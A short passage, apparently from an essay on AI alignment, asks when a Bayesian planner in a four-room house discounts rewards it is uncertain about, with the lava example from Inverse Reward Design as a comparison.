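A Bayesian agent discounts only what it is uncertain about. The planner in the four-room house has no error to correct, so it would discount anything only if it were uncertain about what the owner wants. Even then, as with the lava in *Inverse Reward Design*, it may accept the risk if it maximizes its average estimate. Whether it does depends on how much probability its prior gives to a cold room being a disaster.
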